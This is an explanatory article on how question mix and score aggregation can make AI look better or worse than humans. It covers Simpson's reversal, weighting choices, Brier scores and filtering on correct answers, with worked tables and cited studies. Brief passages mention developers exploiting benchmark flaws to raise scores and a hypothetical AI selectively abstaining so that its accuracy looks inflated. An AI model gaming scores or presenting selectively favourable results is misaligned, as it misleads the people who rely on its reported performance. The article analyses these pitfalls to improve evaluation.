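# How question mix and aggregation choices can make AI look better than humans

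## Items, groups and weights in a comparison of AI with humans

Researchers compare AI systems with people by giving both a set of questions or tasks, scoring the answers, and combining each side's scores into one figure. That figure depends on how well each side answered, but also on which questions were included, in what proportions, and how the scores were combined. Changing the questions or the method of combining scores can enlarge, shrink or reverse a lead even when neither side's ability has changed.

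In a hypothetical test of contract reading, an AI system and a panel of lawyers answer the same 1,000 questions. Of these, 800 are short questions about a single clause, and 200 are long questions that require reading a whole contract.

| Questions | Number | AI correct | Lawyers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 800 | 720 (90%) | 640 (80%) |
| Long | 200 | 80 (40%) | 140 (70%) |
| All questions together | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 780 (78%) |
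| Average of the two percentages | | 65% | 75% |

The AI's developer can report that AI beats lawyers, 80% to 78%, by counting every question equally. The lawyers can report from the same table that they beat the AI, 75% to 65%, by averaging the percentages for short and long questions. Both calculations are correct, but the first gives short questions four times the total weight of long ones because there are four times as many, while the second gives the two groups equal weight.

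### The combined score as a weighted sum

An item is one scored unit, such as a question, a task, a medical case or a mile driven. A stratum (plural strata) is a group of items that are similar in difficulty, length, topic or some other respect that the testers chose before anyone answered. The question mix is the share of items in each stratum, here 80% short and 20% long.

Strata need to be defined before anyone answers the questions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering quiz questions together, sorted the questions by result. AI outscored humans by more than 20 percentage points on 45% of them, and humans outscored AI by that margin on 11%. Both sides did badly on another 18%, and the remaining 26% or so were balanced. These groups show where each side is strong, but they cannot serve as strata, because sorting by result guarantees that AI leads in one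 group and humans in another.

The weight of a stratum is how much it counts in the combined score. If one side scores s₁ on stratum 1, s₂ on stratum 2 and so on, its combined score is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1. With weights equal to the question mix, the AI in the contract test gets 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80. This is the pooled score, the one that comes from throwing all items together and ignoring strata. With equal weights it gets 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65.

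Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, write benchmark accuracy in the same form, with each topic weighted by its number of items. In their hypothetical example, a biology benchmark consists mostly of microbiology, so a model that excels only at microbiology looks good at biology as a whole. If the benchmark has few microbiology items, a model can be bad at microbiology and still score well overall. They found a real imbalance in ARC-Easy, a set of science questions in which biology outweighs geography, physics and chemistry.

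In computer science, the two most common choices are called the micro-average, which gives every item equal weight, and the macro-average, which gives every category equal weight (*Text Classification Algorithms*, 2019). The difference can be large on real data. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared paid human raters with AI models on the same items from eight datasets, with tasks such as spotting a deceptive message or deciding whether a household robot should refuse an order. On the 3,163 test items, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and committees of three raters practically tied, at 64.9% and 64.6%. Recalculating from the dataset scores with each dataset weighted equally gives Gemini about 65% and the humans a little over 58%.

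Most of that change comes from one small dataset about bias and fairness, on which Gemini scored 72.4% and the humans 37.9%. Its 58 items carry under 2% of the weight in the item average but 12.5% in the dataset average. Neither weighting is correct by default. An item average makes sense if the mix of items resembles the work someone wants done, but a benchmark's mix often reflects only which questions were easy to collect. Weighting datasets equally stops a large one from dominating the average, but it also lets 58 items count as much as 1,227.

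Sometimes it hardly matters whether scores are averaged over tasks or over categories. *GENEB* (2026) compared 40 AI models of genetic sequences on 100 tasks in 13 categories, and both methods ranked the models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.988, where 1 means the same order).

### The human baseline

The human baseline is the human result with which an AI score is compared. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demanding standard in which a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education do the same tasks as the AI, under the same instructions and with the same tools. Few published baselines come close to meeting this standard, and even with identical items, researchers must choose whose answer counts as the human one. On the cultural-knowledge questions in the data of Shi and colleagues, Gemini scored 67.0%, which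 is higher than the 60.2% average for single raters but lower than the 71.0% for committees of three raters who voted on each answer.

In a similar case from mathematics, the research group Epoch AI invited about forty strong mathematicians and students in 2025 to attempt 23 of the 300 questions in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the eight teams averaged 19%, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 22%, and the teams combined scored 35%, counting a problem as solved if any team solved it. The AI beat the average team but lost to the combined teams. Epoch AI considers the 35% too generous to the humans, who had up to eight attempts at each problem against the model's one, and the 19% a little harsh, since no team had an expert in every field. With only 23 questions, each counts for over four percentage points, so 22% against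 19% is close to a draw.

### Accuracy and the Brier score

Some tests ask for a probability instead of an answer. The usual score for these goes back to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who wanted a score for rain forecasts that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs (*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, 1950).

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) sets out the modern form of the Brier score. If p is the probability given to "yes", and y is 1 when the answer is yes and 0 when it is no, the score for one question is (p − y)². The Brier score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it rains. One who gives it 0.6 scores (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if the day is dry. Brier's original formula adds the squared gaps for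 "rain" and "no rain", so for a yes-or-no question it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly twice the modern figure.

Accuracy counts a forecast as right if the probability was on the correct side of 0.5, no matter how far from 0.5 it was. Suppose Ann and Ben each forecast ten events. Ann always gives her favoured outcome a probability of 0.55, and she is right eight times. Ben is right seven times, at 0.9, and wrong three times, at 0.6. Ann wins on accuracy, 80% to 70%. Ben wins on the Brier score, where lower is better, by 0.115 to about 0.22, because he was much more confident in his correct forecasts than in his wrong ones.

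Forecasters also get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes that rain has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 0.7 and a worse score, 0.30, by saying 1. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". Accuracy gives the same credit for 0.7 as for 1, which is why Paleka and colleagues accept it as a sanity check on yes-or-no questions but never as the main measure. One weakness of the Brier score is that its average also depends on the base rate, the share of questions whose answer is yes.

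### Three situations in which a total misleads

A combined score can mislead when AI and humans answered different items, when they answered the same items but AI did better on some groups of items and humans on others, or when the score is not a simple average.

When AI and humans answer different items, their question mixes differ, and so do the weights of the strata in their total scores. Part of the gap between the totals then reflects the difference in mix rather than performance within strata. Statisticians call that part a composition effect. In the extreme case, Simpson's reversal, one side leads in every stratum and the other leads in the pooled score. Differences in question mix could easily distort a comparison of FrontierMath scores. Human teams averaged 19% on the 23 questions in their competition, and o4-mini scored 19% on the full benchmark, but 70% of the competition questions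 were at research level, against 40% of the full set.

Testing people and AI systems on different items distorts a comparison less when the items are chosen at random. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks on which AI systems had overtaken the human scores. On almost every task, the systems took the whole test and people took a small part of it. For BoolQ, a task of yes-or-no questions, people answered 100 randomly drawn items, or 3% of the test. The mix of items should therefore resemble that of the whole test, but the human score is still subject to chance variation. People scored 89.0% and the best of the leading systems scored 92.4%. A score near 89% on 100 items has a standard error of about three points, so the system's 3.4-point lead is barely larger than the standard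 error of the human score.

When AI and humans answer the same items, differences in question mix can't distort the gap, but the weights still matter if AI leads in some strata and humans lead in others. This is true of the contract test and of the data of Shi and colleagues, in which the raters beat Gemini on three of the eight datasets and lost on the other five. The results in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) are much less sensitive to the weights. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini beat the human majority vote on eight of nine datasets, mostly by more than ten points, and trailed by under two points on the ninth, which tests deception detection. Humans would lead overall only if that dataset got nearly all the weight.

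When a total is not a simple average, the order of the steps can change the answer. Suppose an AI and a radiologist each outline two tumours on scans, and the score is the area where the outline and the true tumour overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. On the large tumour the AI gets 90/100 and the radiologist 80/100. On the small one the AI gets 2/10 and the radiologist 8/10. Adding up the areas before dividing gives the AI 92/110, or 84%, and the radiologist 88/110, or 80%. Dividing first and then averaging gives the AI 55% and the radiologist 80%. *From Formulas to Protocols* (2026), a study of such image scores, notes that with ratios, when the averaging happens can change rankings as well as scores.

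*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) showed that two formulas, both called "macro F1", can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly) with recall (the share of the items that should have been flagged that actually were). One formula averages the F1 scores of the categories, while the other averages precision and recall across categories before combining them.

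The same applies to skill scores. A skill score is the improvement over a reference forecast, as a share of the greatest possible improvement. For Brier scores, it equals 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the reference score. Say a forecaster gets 0.20 on one set of questions where the reference gets 0.25, and 0.02 on an equally large set where the reference gets 0.05. The skill scores are 20% and 60%, which average 40%. Averaging the Brier scores first gives 0.11 for the forecaster and 0.15 for the reference, a skill score of only 27%.

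Some leaderboards average ranks instead of scores when tasks are scored on different scales. *What are the best systems?* (2022) found in simulations that doubling the scores on one task badly distorted a ranking based on mean scores and did not change one based on ranks. But averaging ranks ignores the size of each lead, and adding a third competitor can reverse the order of the other two.

### Why comparisons with humans are especially exposed

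Two AI models can usually take the same full test, but people have to be recruited and paid, get tired, and cannot answer a question afresh once they have seen it. So the AI answers every question, often many times, while people answer a small selection once. Xu and colleagues took 20 answers per item from GPT-5-mini and three to five from people. Human results also become outdated, because repeating the human test for each new model is expensive. On the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench, superforecasters (people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) last made predictions in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that the current comparison therefore rests on a statistical extrapolation.

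These distortions can arise without any intent to mislead. Shi and colleagues report an error in their own comparison of raters with and without AI help. Some older ratings had no label, and the software counted them as "without help". On one dataset, this gave the unassisted group about seven votes per question, compared with about three for the others. Larger panels vote more accurately, so the unassisted raters looked better than the assisted ones until the team found the error and removed the old ratings. Paleka and colleagues likewise say that developers can end up exploiting a flaw in a forecasting benchmark simply by trying to improve their scores.

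The error does not always favour AI. In the data of Shi and colleagues, Gemini leads by about seven points with equal weights, but the item average nearly hides that lead. Epoch AI also recalculated its competition results with the difficulty mix of the full FrontierMath benchmark, which has fewer research-level problems. The average team's score rose from 19% to about 30% and o4-mini's from 22% to about 37%, so the model's lead grew from three points to seven. Epoch AI doubts the adjustment because o4-mini actually scored 19% on the full benchmark. The discrepancy may have arisen because the easier competition problems were easy even for their level.

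## When AI and humans answer different questions: Simpson's reversal

A tax office sends most routine questions to an AI and most difficult ones to its staff. The AI and the staff each answer 100 questions, and an auditor marks the answers.

| Questions | AI answered | AI correct | Staff answered | Staff correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 19 (95%) |
| Hard | 20 | 10 (50%) | 80 | 48 (60%) |
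| All questions together | 100 | 82 (82%) | 100 | 67 (67%) |

The staff score 5 points higher than the AI on easy questions and 10 points higher on hard ones, but the AI's pooled score is 15 points higher. This Simpson's reversal occurs because the AI answered mostly easy questions, on which both sides score at least 90%, while the staff answered mostly hard ones, on which neither side scores above 60%.

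In symbols, let aᵢ and hᵢ be the AI and human scores on stratum i, and let uᵢ and vᵢ be the shares of each side's questions that fall in that stratum. The humans suffer a reversal when hᵢ > aᵢ for every i and yet

u₁a₁ + u₂a₂ + … > v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + …

A difference in question mix can also enlarge a real lead. Suppose the AI scored 95% on easy questions and 65% on hard ones, while the staff scored 90% and 60%. The AI would lead by five points on both kinds of question. With the same division of work, the pooled scores would be 89% for the AI and 66% for the staff, a lead of 23 points.

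### Splitting the gap into composition and performance

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide the difference between two rates into a part that comes from the mix and a part that comes from performance within strata. For each stratum, the composition part is the difference in weights times the average of the two scores. The performance part is the difference in scores times the average of the two weights:

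(uᵢ − vᵢ) × (aᵢ + hᵢ)/2 + (aᵢ − hᵢ) × (uᵢ + vᵢ)/2

Multiplying this out leaves uᵢaᵢ − vᵢhᵢ, because the other terms cancel. Adding up the strata therefore gives exactly the pooled gap. For the tax office, in percentage points:

| Stratum | Composition | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | (0.8 − 0.2) × 92.5 = +55.5 | (90 − 95) × 0.5 = −2.5 |
| Hard | (0.2 − 0.8) × 55 = −33 | (50 − 60) × 0.5 = −5 |
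| Total | +22.5 | −7.5 |

The AI leads by 15 points because its easier questions add 22.5 points and its weaker answers subtract 7.5. In the composition column, only the total has a clear meaning. The +55.5, for example, is large just because both sides score highly on easy questions.

Taking the midpoint of the two mixes is a convention. The performance part would be −6 and the composition part +21 with the AI's mix, or −9 and +24 with the staff's mix. The performance part is negative in each case because the staff lead in both strata.

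The split is also less accurate when the AI and the staff get questions of different difficulty within a stratum. If the office gives its staff the hardest of the hard questions, the two sides' "hard" scores still refer to different work, and the performance part still includes some of the composition effect.

### When a reversal can and cannot happen

A plain weighted average cannot reverse a lead held in every stratum if both sides have the same weights. To prove this, write w₁, w₂ and so on for the shared weights. The difference between the combined scores is then

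(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …) − (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …) = w₁(a₁ − h₁) + w₂(a₂ − h₂) + …

If the humans lead in every stratum, every bracket on the right is negative. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so at least one is positive. The sum is therefore negative, and the humans lead overall. This holds for any shared weights, even 99% easy and 1% hard. The right-hand side is an average of the stratum gaps, so it lies between the smallest and largest gaps. Shared weights therefore also rule out the 23-point lead made from two five-point leads.

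The second result depends on measuring the gap as a difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) notes that it fails for the odds ratio, a common measure in medicine that divides one side's odds of success by the other's. Suppose an AI beats humans by 90% to 50% on easy questions and by 50% to 10% on hard ones, and each side answers as many easy questions as hard ones. The odds ratio is 9 for both kinds of question, but it falls to 5.4 for the pooled scores of 70% and 30%. The AI's lead is 40 points in all three cases.

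Even when the mixes differ, a reversal is possible only if the two sides' ranges of stratum scores overlap. Each side's pooled score lies between its worst and best stratum scores, so if an AI's worst is higher than the humans' best, no mix can put the humans ahead. At the tax office the AI's scores range from 50% to 90% and the staff's from 60% to 95%, so a reversal is possible, and the division of work doesn't have to be very lopsided to produce one. If 20% of the staff's questions are easy, they score 67% overall, and the AI scores higher than that once easy questions make up more than 42.5% of its own set.

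Estimates of how often reversals occur depend heavily on how the questions were allocated. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman (2009) in which at most about 3% of randomly generated tables contained a reversal. A 2026 course chapter on data science, *Case study*, simulated 2,000 comparisons in which method A was better than method B by one to eight points on both easy and hard cases. A got mostly hard cases and B mostly easy ones, and A did worse than B in 99.5% of the comparisons when the cases were pooled. The second simulation more closely resembles the tax office, or any workplace that gives routine work to a machine and the rest to people.

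Random allocation makes the two mixes similar, apart from chance differences that shrink as the number of questions grows. The human scores on SuperGLUE came from random samples of the questions, which kept the mixes similar in the same way.

### The classic cases

The statistician Edward Simpson described the problem in 1951 with an example of a treatment that helped men and women separately. When the two groups were combined, treated and untreated patients both recovered 50% of the time, so the difference disappeared but did not reverse. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, traces related observations to Karl Pearson in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903, and the first full reversal to a 1934 work by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. Colin Blyth called the problem a paradox in 1972.

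The best-known real case concerns graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell analysed in *Science* in 1975. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives the numbers of applicants and the admission rates for the six largest departments. The table turns the numbers into shares of each sex's applicants:

| Department | Share of male applicants | Share of female applicants | Admission rate, men | Admission rate, women |
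|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | 6% | 62% | 82% |
| B | 21% | 1% | 63% | 68% |
| C | 12% | 32% | 37% | 34% |
| D | 15% | 20% | 33% | 35% |
| E | 7% | 21% | 28% | 24% |
| F | 14% | 19% | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 100% (2,691 men) | 100% (1,835 women) | 45% | 30% |

Men's overall admission rate was 15 points higher than women's, but just over half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, compared with only 7% of the women. Weighting each department's admission rates by its share of all applicants gives 39% for men and 43% for women, according to the University of Pennsylvania page. This is not a complete Simpson's reversal, because men had the higher rate in departments C and E. Still, the difference in where men and women applied was large enough to change which sex had the higher overall rate.

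Data on kidney stone treatment show a complete reversal. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, reported success in 78% of 350 patients after open surgery and 83% of 350 after percutaneous nephrolithotomy, in which surgeons remove the stone through a small puncture. Yet open surgery had the higher success rate for both small and large stones. Surgeons had used it mostly on large stones, which are harder to clear.

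*Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* attributes a quick check for reversals to the statistician Jerome Cornfield. With two strata, a reversal is possible only if the gap between the strata is bigger than the pooled gap between the two sides. In the figures above, the success rate was 16 points higher for small stones than for large ones (88% against 72%), but only five points higher for one treatment than for the other. At the tax office, the two sides together got 91% of the easy questions right and 58% of the hard ones, a gap of 33 points, while the AI's pooled lead was 15 points. Passing the check doesn't prove that a reversal has occurred, because no gap between strata can cause one if both sides have the same mix of strata.

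### Whether the pooled or the stratified answer is right

If the tax office wants to know what share of the AI's answers were correct last month, the answer is 82%. The stratified scores become relevant when it asks whether the AI would do better than the staff on the same questions. That is a question about cause and effect, and Pearl argues that no statistical calculation on the table can settle it alone. Applied to AI and humans, his argument runs as follows:

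1. The aim is to find out how the result would change if the AI answered a question instead of a person.
2. The two sides' scores can differ because of who answered, but also because of something else that is linked both to who answered and to the result. At the tax office, hard questions go mostly to the staff and are also more likely to get a wrong answer.
3. Comparing the sides at the same level of difficulty removes this second source of difference. The office set the difficulty of a question before anyone answered it, in the sense that neither the AI nor the staff could change it, so the comparison leaves the effect of the answerer intact.
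4. Comparing the sides at the same level of something that the answerer influenced can remove part of the effect under study, or introduce a new distortion.

Testers should stratify on what is fixed before the system acts, not on the consequences of its actions. Under Pearl's back-door criterion, the formal version of this rule, a single stratifying variable must not be a consequence of the treatment (here, the choice of who answers), and it must block every non-causal path between that choice and the result.

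The same numbers can call for the opposite conclusion when the rows of the table mean something different. Suppose the office had assigned all 200 questions at random, and the rows were "asked the customer for missing details" and "did not ask" instead of "easy" and "hard". The AI asked for details on 80 of its 100 questions, and the staff on 20 of theirs. Asking is part of how each side works and one reason the AI does well, so the AI's pooled lead of 82% to 67% is the right result, and stratifying would hide one of its advantages. *Causal inference*, a review of a textbook on the subject, retells a medical version with the same figures in both cases. The stratified result is the right one when the groups are men and women, but not when they are patients with high and low blood pressure after taking a drug that lowers it.

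Pearl also explains why people find reversals surprising. An action that makes an outcome more likely in every subpopulation must make it more likely in the whole population, as long as the action does not change the subpopulations' relative sizes. This "sure-thing" theorem matches the common intuition that a drug cannot help men, help women and harm people in general. Readers of a pooled table apply that intuition to figures that do not measure the effect of an action, because the treated and untreated groups started with different mixes of men and women.

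Stratifying on something that happened before the questions were answered is a useful rule of thumb, but Pearl warns that timing alone doesn't determine whether to stratify on a variable. Suppose the office sends all questions from business customers to its staff and all others to the AI, and that business questions are no harder on average. The pooled comparison is then fair. Now suppose a clerk marks a question "urgent" if it comes from a business or is complex. The mark exists before anyone answers, but stratifying on it would distort the result. The AI's urgent questions are all complex, while the staff's include simple ones from businesses, so the AI would look worse on urgent questions only because its urgent questions were harder.

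Stratifying on more variables does not always help either. Pearl constructs an example in which each additional adjustment reverses the result, and the correct answer alternates between the combined and the divided data. In other cases neither answer is right, because the recorded strata capture only some of the factors that affect both who answers which questions and how well they do. A rough label such as "hard" can easily miss some of these factors.

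### Filtering on correct answers

Whether an answer is correct depends on who gave it, so an evaluation that keeps only correct answers filters by something the answerer affects. Some published analyses of model reasoning do this by including only questions that the model answered correctly. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured how much this can matter. A chain of thought is the reasoning that an AI model writes before its answer, and it is faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer.

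Pan and Pan gave models arithmetic problems made of linked steps, and then the same problems with one intermediate value changed. A model passed if its new answer matched the one a program computed from the changed value. Because the program could compute this answer for every problem, they could compare the pass rate on all problems with the pass rate on only those the model had solved in their original form.

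GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, solved 515 of 1,000 original problems and passed on 507 of the changed ones. It did both on 299. Its pass rate was therefore 50.7% on all problems but 299/515, or 58.1%, on the ones it had solved. If A stands for passing and C for solving the original, the difference is

Cov(A, C) / P(C) = (0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515) / 0.515 ≈ 0.074

or 7.4 percentage points. The numerator is the covariance, which measures how far passing and solving go together. The filter has no effect if the two are unrelated, or if the model solves everything and the filter removes nothing.

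Part of the increase comes from a change in the mix of problems. Problems with a single step that could be changed made up 11.5% of the full set but 16.7% of those that GLM-5.3 solved, while problems with eight such steps fell from 12.3% to 8.5%. The model passed on 92% of the first kind and about 42% of the second, so keeping only the solved problems shifted the mix towards those on which it tended to pass. Pan and Pan attribute 42.8% of the gap to differences in the number of steps. When they grouped the same problems by how far the change moved the correct answer, the share was 26.6%. The share attributed to the mix of problems therefore depends on how the problems are grouped, and both groupings left most of the gap unexplained.

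The filter raised the pass rates of three other models by 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, although the two smaller increases could be due to chance. Because the increases differ, the filter can distort comparisons between models, and in a simulation by Pan and Pan it reversed one. Model A passed on 45% of all problems and model B on 70%, but on correctly solved problems alone, A passed on 50.4% and B on 30.8%. B relied on its written reasoning more often but rarely reached a correct answer that way, so the filter removed most of the cases in which it was faithful. The simulation assumes that models can also get answers through shortcuts that bypass the written reasoning. Pan and Pan did not detect such shortcuts in the real models under ordinary instructions, so they showed only that the reversal is possible.

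The same problem would arise if judges compared AI and human explanations but rated only those that accompanied correct answers. AI and humans get different questions right, so the judges would be rating explanations for different sets of questions. Pan and Pan recommend that evaluators score every case if possible, and otherwise state which cases they kept.

### Skipped and self-selected questions

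Even if both sides get the same questions, they can answer different mixes if one side chooses which to answer. Suppose humans answer all 100 questions on a test, but an AI system abstains (declines to answer) whenever it finds a question difficult.

| Questions | AI answered | AI correct | Humans answered | Humans correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 of 50 | 34 (85%) | 50 of 50 | 45 (90%) |
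| Hard | 10 of 50 | 5 (50%) | 50 of 50 | 30 (60%) |
| All answered questions | 50 | 39 (78%) | 100 | 75 (75%) |

The AI leads by 78% to 75% on answered questions, although the humans beat it on both easy and hard ones. If the testers count skipped questions as wrong, the AI's score drops to 39%. If they assume that it would have done as well on the skipped questions in each stratum as on the ones it answered there, it gets 67.5%. That figure is probably too high, because the AI also skipped the questions within each stratum that it was more likely to get wrong. Without further testing, the testers can be certain only that its score on the full set would be between 39%, if it got every skipped question wrong, and 89%, if it got every one right.

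Testers can also score the humans on only the 50 questions the AI answered. If the humans did as well on these as on other questions in the same stratum, they would get 36 of the 40 easy ones and 6 of the 10 hard ones right, or 84% against the AI's 78%. The AI chose these questions, so the comparison favours it. A human lead would therefore be strong evidence that the humans are better, while an AI lead would show only that the AI is better on the questions it chose.

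Abstaining can still be useful if a system recognises its own likely mistakes, because an organisation can then pass those questions to a person. In the example, humans who took over the 50 skipped questions could expect to get 9 of the 10 easy ones and 24 of the 40 hard ones right. With the AI's 39 correct answers, the total would be 72, three fewer than the humans got alone, with half the human work. Readers can see this trade-off when the share of questions answered is reported alongside the accuracy, but not from the 78% figure alone.

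People select their questions too. Participants in an open forecasting tournament often answer only questions on subjects they know, which is one reason organisers adjust scores for difficulty. Test-takers who run out of time leave the last or longest questions blank, and specialists see patients whom other doctors have already found hard to diagnose. Operators of automated cars choose the roads and weather the cars drive in, which affects any comparison of crash rates.

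Sometimes one side's decisions determine which answers anyone can check. For example, a bank comparing an AI system with its loan officers can find out whether an applicant would repay only by making the loan. If the officers decided who got loans, the bank can score the AI's predictions only for applicants the officers considered safe. It has no results for the applicants they turned down, some of whom the AI might have correctly judged to be good risks.

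## When both answer the same questions: how weights choose the winner

If an AI does better on some kinds of question and humans do better on others, the overall winner depends on how much weight each kind gets, even when both answer the same questions.

### The break-even weight

Suppose the AI leads by a points in one stratum and the humans lead by h points in the other. If the first stratum has weight w, the second has weight 1 − w, and the AI's overall lead is

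wa − (1 − w)h

This is positive when wa > (1 − w)h. Adding wh to both sides gives w(a + h) > h, so the AI leads overall only if

w > h / (a + h)

Suppose the AI leads by 2 points on short questions and humans lead by 4 points on long ones. The break-even weight for short questions is 4/(2+4), or two-thirds, and the AI wins overall only if their weight is higher than that. At 80% it leads by 0.8 points, and at 50% it trails by 1 point. In the contract test, the AI led by 10 points on short questions and humans led by 30 on long ones, so the break-even weight was 75%, just below the 80% that short questions had in the pooled score.

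Small leads make the break-even weight uncertain. If the AI's true lead on short questions could be from 1 to 3 points, the break-even weight could be from 80% down to 57%. A test with 70% short questions would then leave the winner in doubt, even if everyone agreed that 70% was the right share.

With more than two strata, a is the AI's average lead in the strata where it is ahead, h is the humans' average lead in the rest, and w is the combined weight of the first group. These averages depend on the weights within each group, so there is no longer a single break-even point.

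*Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban, 2026) provides a real example, although it compares AI models only with each other. Six models used marking instructions in eight languages to mark the same software, which AI agents had written for 55 tasks. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-4o's average mark was 35.6 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English and 11.3 points lower in Spanish. GPT-4o therefore has the higher weighted average across these two languages if English gets more than 24% of the weight. Seven of the 15 pairs of models swapped places between languages. The marks measure how generous each model is, not how accurately it judges.

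### Microsoft's diagnosis study

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO in *Science*. In this system, AI agents work through a medical case like a panel of doctors. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results for two sets of cases. The physicians scored 36% when they could use textbooks and online references.

| Cases | AI correct | Physicians correct | AI lead |
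|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard published cases | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

If the hard cases have weight w, the AI's lead is 33 + 14w points. It ranges from 33 to 47, so no weighting of the two sets puts the physicians ahead.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe the design in an earlier version of the study, which used only the hard cases. They turned 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises:

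1. The physician or AI reads a summary of two or three sentences about the patient.
2. They ask questions or order tests. A language model with access to the full case, the "gatekeeper", reveals only the findings they request. If the report lacks a result, the gatekeeper invents one that fits the case, because an answer of "not available" would hint that the request was off track.
3. They commit to one diagnosis, and a second language model marks it from 1 to 5 against the published one. A mark of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

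In that version, 21 American and British generalist physicians with a median of 12 years' experience averaged 19.9%, and the best of them reached 41%. Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines or other outside sources, partly because the published cases are online. The physicians also saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the headline AI scores covered all 304. The AI systems tended to do better on those 56, so this mismatch slightly understated the AI's lead.

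The *Science* version includes a fairer human baseline. Physicians scored 22% on the hard cases without references and 36% with them, so the AI's lead fell from 61 points to 47. That 14-point drop is as large as the effect of moving all the weight from one set of cases to the other. The physicians still worked alone, and EconoTimes notes that the comparison did not include teams of specialists. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that generalists might refer such cases to a specialist, and ask whether an AI should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team.

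The AI's lead also holds only for the kinds of case in the study. The journal cases include no healthy patients and no harmless complaints, so they can't show how often the AI would diagnose a disease in someone who doesn't have one. The second set comes from a database of emergency admissions, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). If physicians beat the AI by 10 points on routine visits, which neither set covers, they would lead overall once those visits had more than 33/43, or 77%, of the weight and emergency cases had the rest. A family doctor's work might well be that routine, but nobody knows whether physicians have such a lead.

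The same reasoning applies to accuracy and cost. In the 2025 version, the physicians' tests and visits cost an estimated $2,963 per case. One version of MAI-DxO reached 79.9% accuracy at about $2,400 per case. It was both more accurate and cheaper than the physicians, so it wins however much weight a hospital gives to cost. The most accurate version reached 85.5% at $7,184. It cost about $6,400 more than the physicians for each additional correct diagnosis, so a hospital's choice between that version and the physicians would depend on how much it values a correct diagnosis.

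### How capability indices set their weights

A composite index combines several benchmarks into one number, so its designers have to choose weights. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a widely used example. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations in four categories. Each category has a quarter of the weight, regardless of its number of questions:

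| Category | Evaluations | Questions or tasks | Weight in the index | Weight if every item counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | 3 | 848 | 25% | 16% |
| Coding | 2 | 198 | 25% | 4% |
| Science | 2 | 110 | 25% | 2% |
| General | 2 | 4,000 | 25% | 78% |

Within the categories, each evaluation has a weight of 5%, 10% or 15%. A set of 3,000 short factual questions and a set of 70 scientific computing tasks both have 15%, so one computing task counts as much as about 43 factual questions. Weighting every item equally would be hard to defend, because short factual questions would then make up most of the index. But giving each category a quarter of the weight is also a judgement, and a hospital or a software company could reasonably choose different weights. Artificial Analysis cautions that the index may not apply directly to every use. ForecastBench also gives equal weight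 to its two kinds of forecasting question.

The published weights also don't show how much each evaluation affects the ranking, because that depends on how far apart the scores are. If all the competitors score between 92% and 96% on an evaluation with 15% of the weight, it can separate them by at most 0.6 points. An evaluation with 5% of the weight can separate them by up to 3 points if their scores range from 20% to 80%.

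Designers also choose how to combine the parts of a single task. One evaluation in the index, which tests answers about long PDF documents, uses an "all-pass" rule, under which an answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion. Suppose an AI and a person each do ten tasks with ten criteria per task. The AI meets nine criteria on every task. The person meets all ten on six tasks and five on each of the other four. The AI wins by 90% to 80% on the share of criteria met, but the person wins by 60% to 0% under the all-pass rule. The all-pass rule is the better measure if one missed criterion makes a document useless, but the share of criteria met is probably more informative if someone will correct the document anyway.

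### When subgroups disagree

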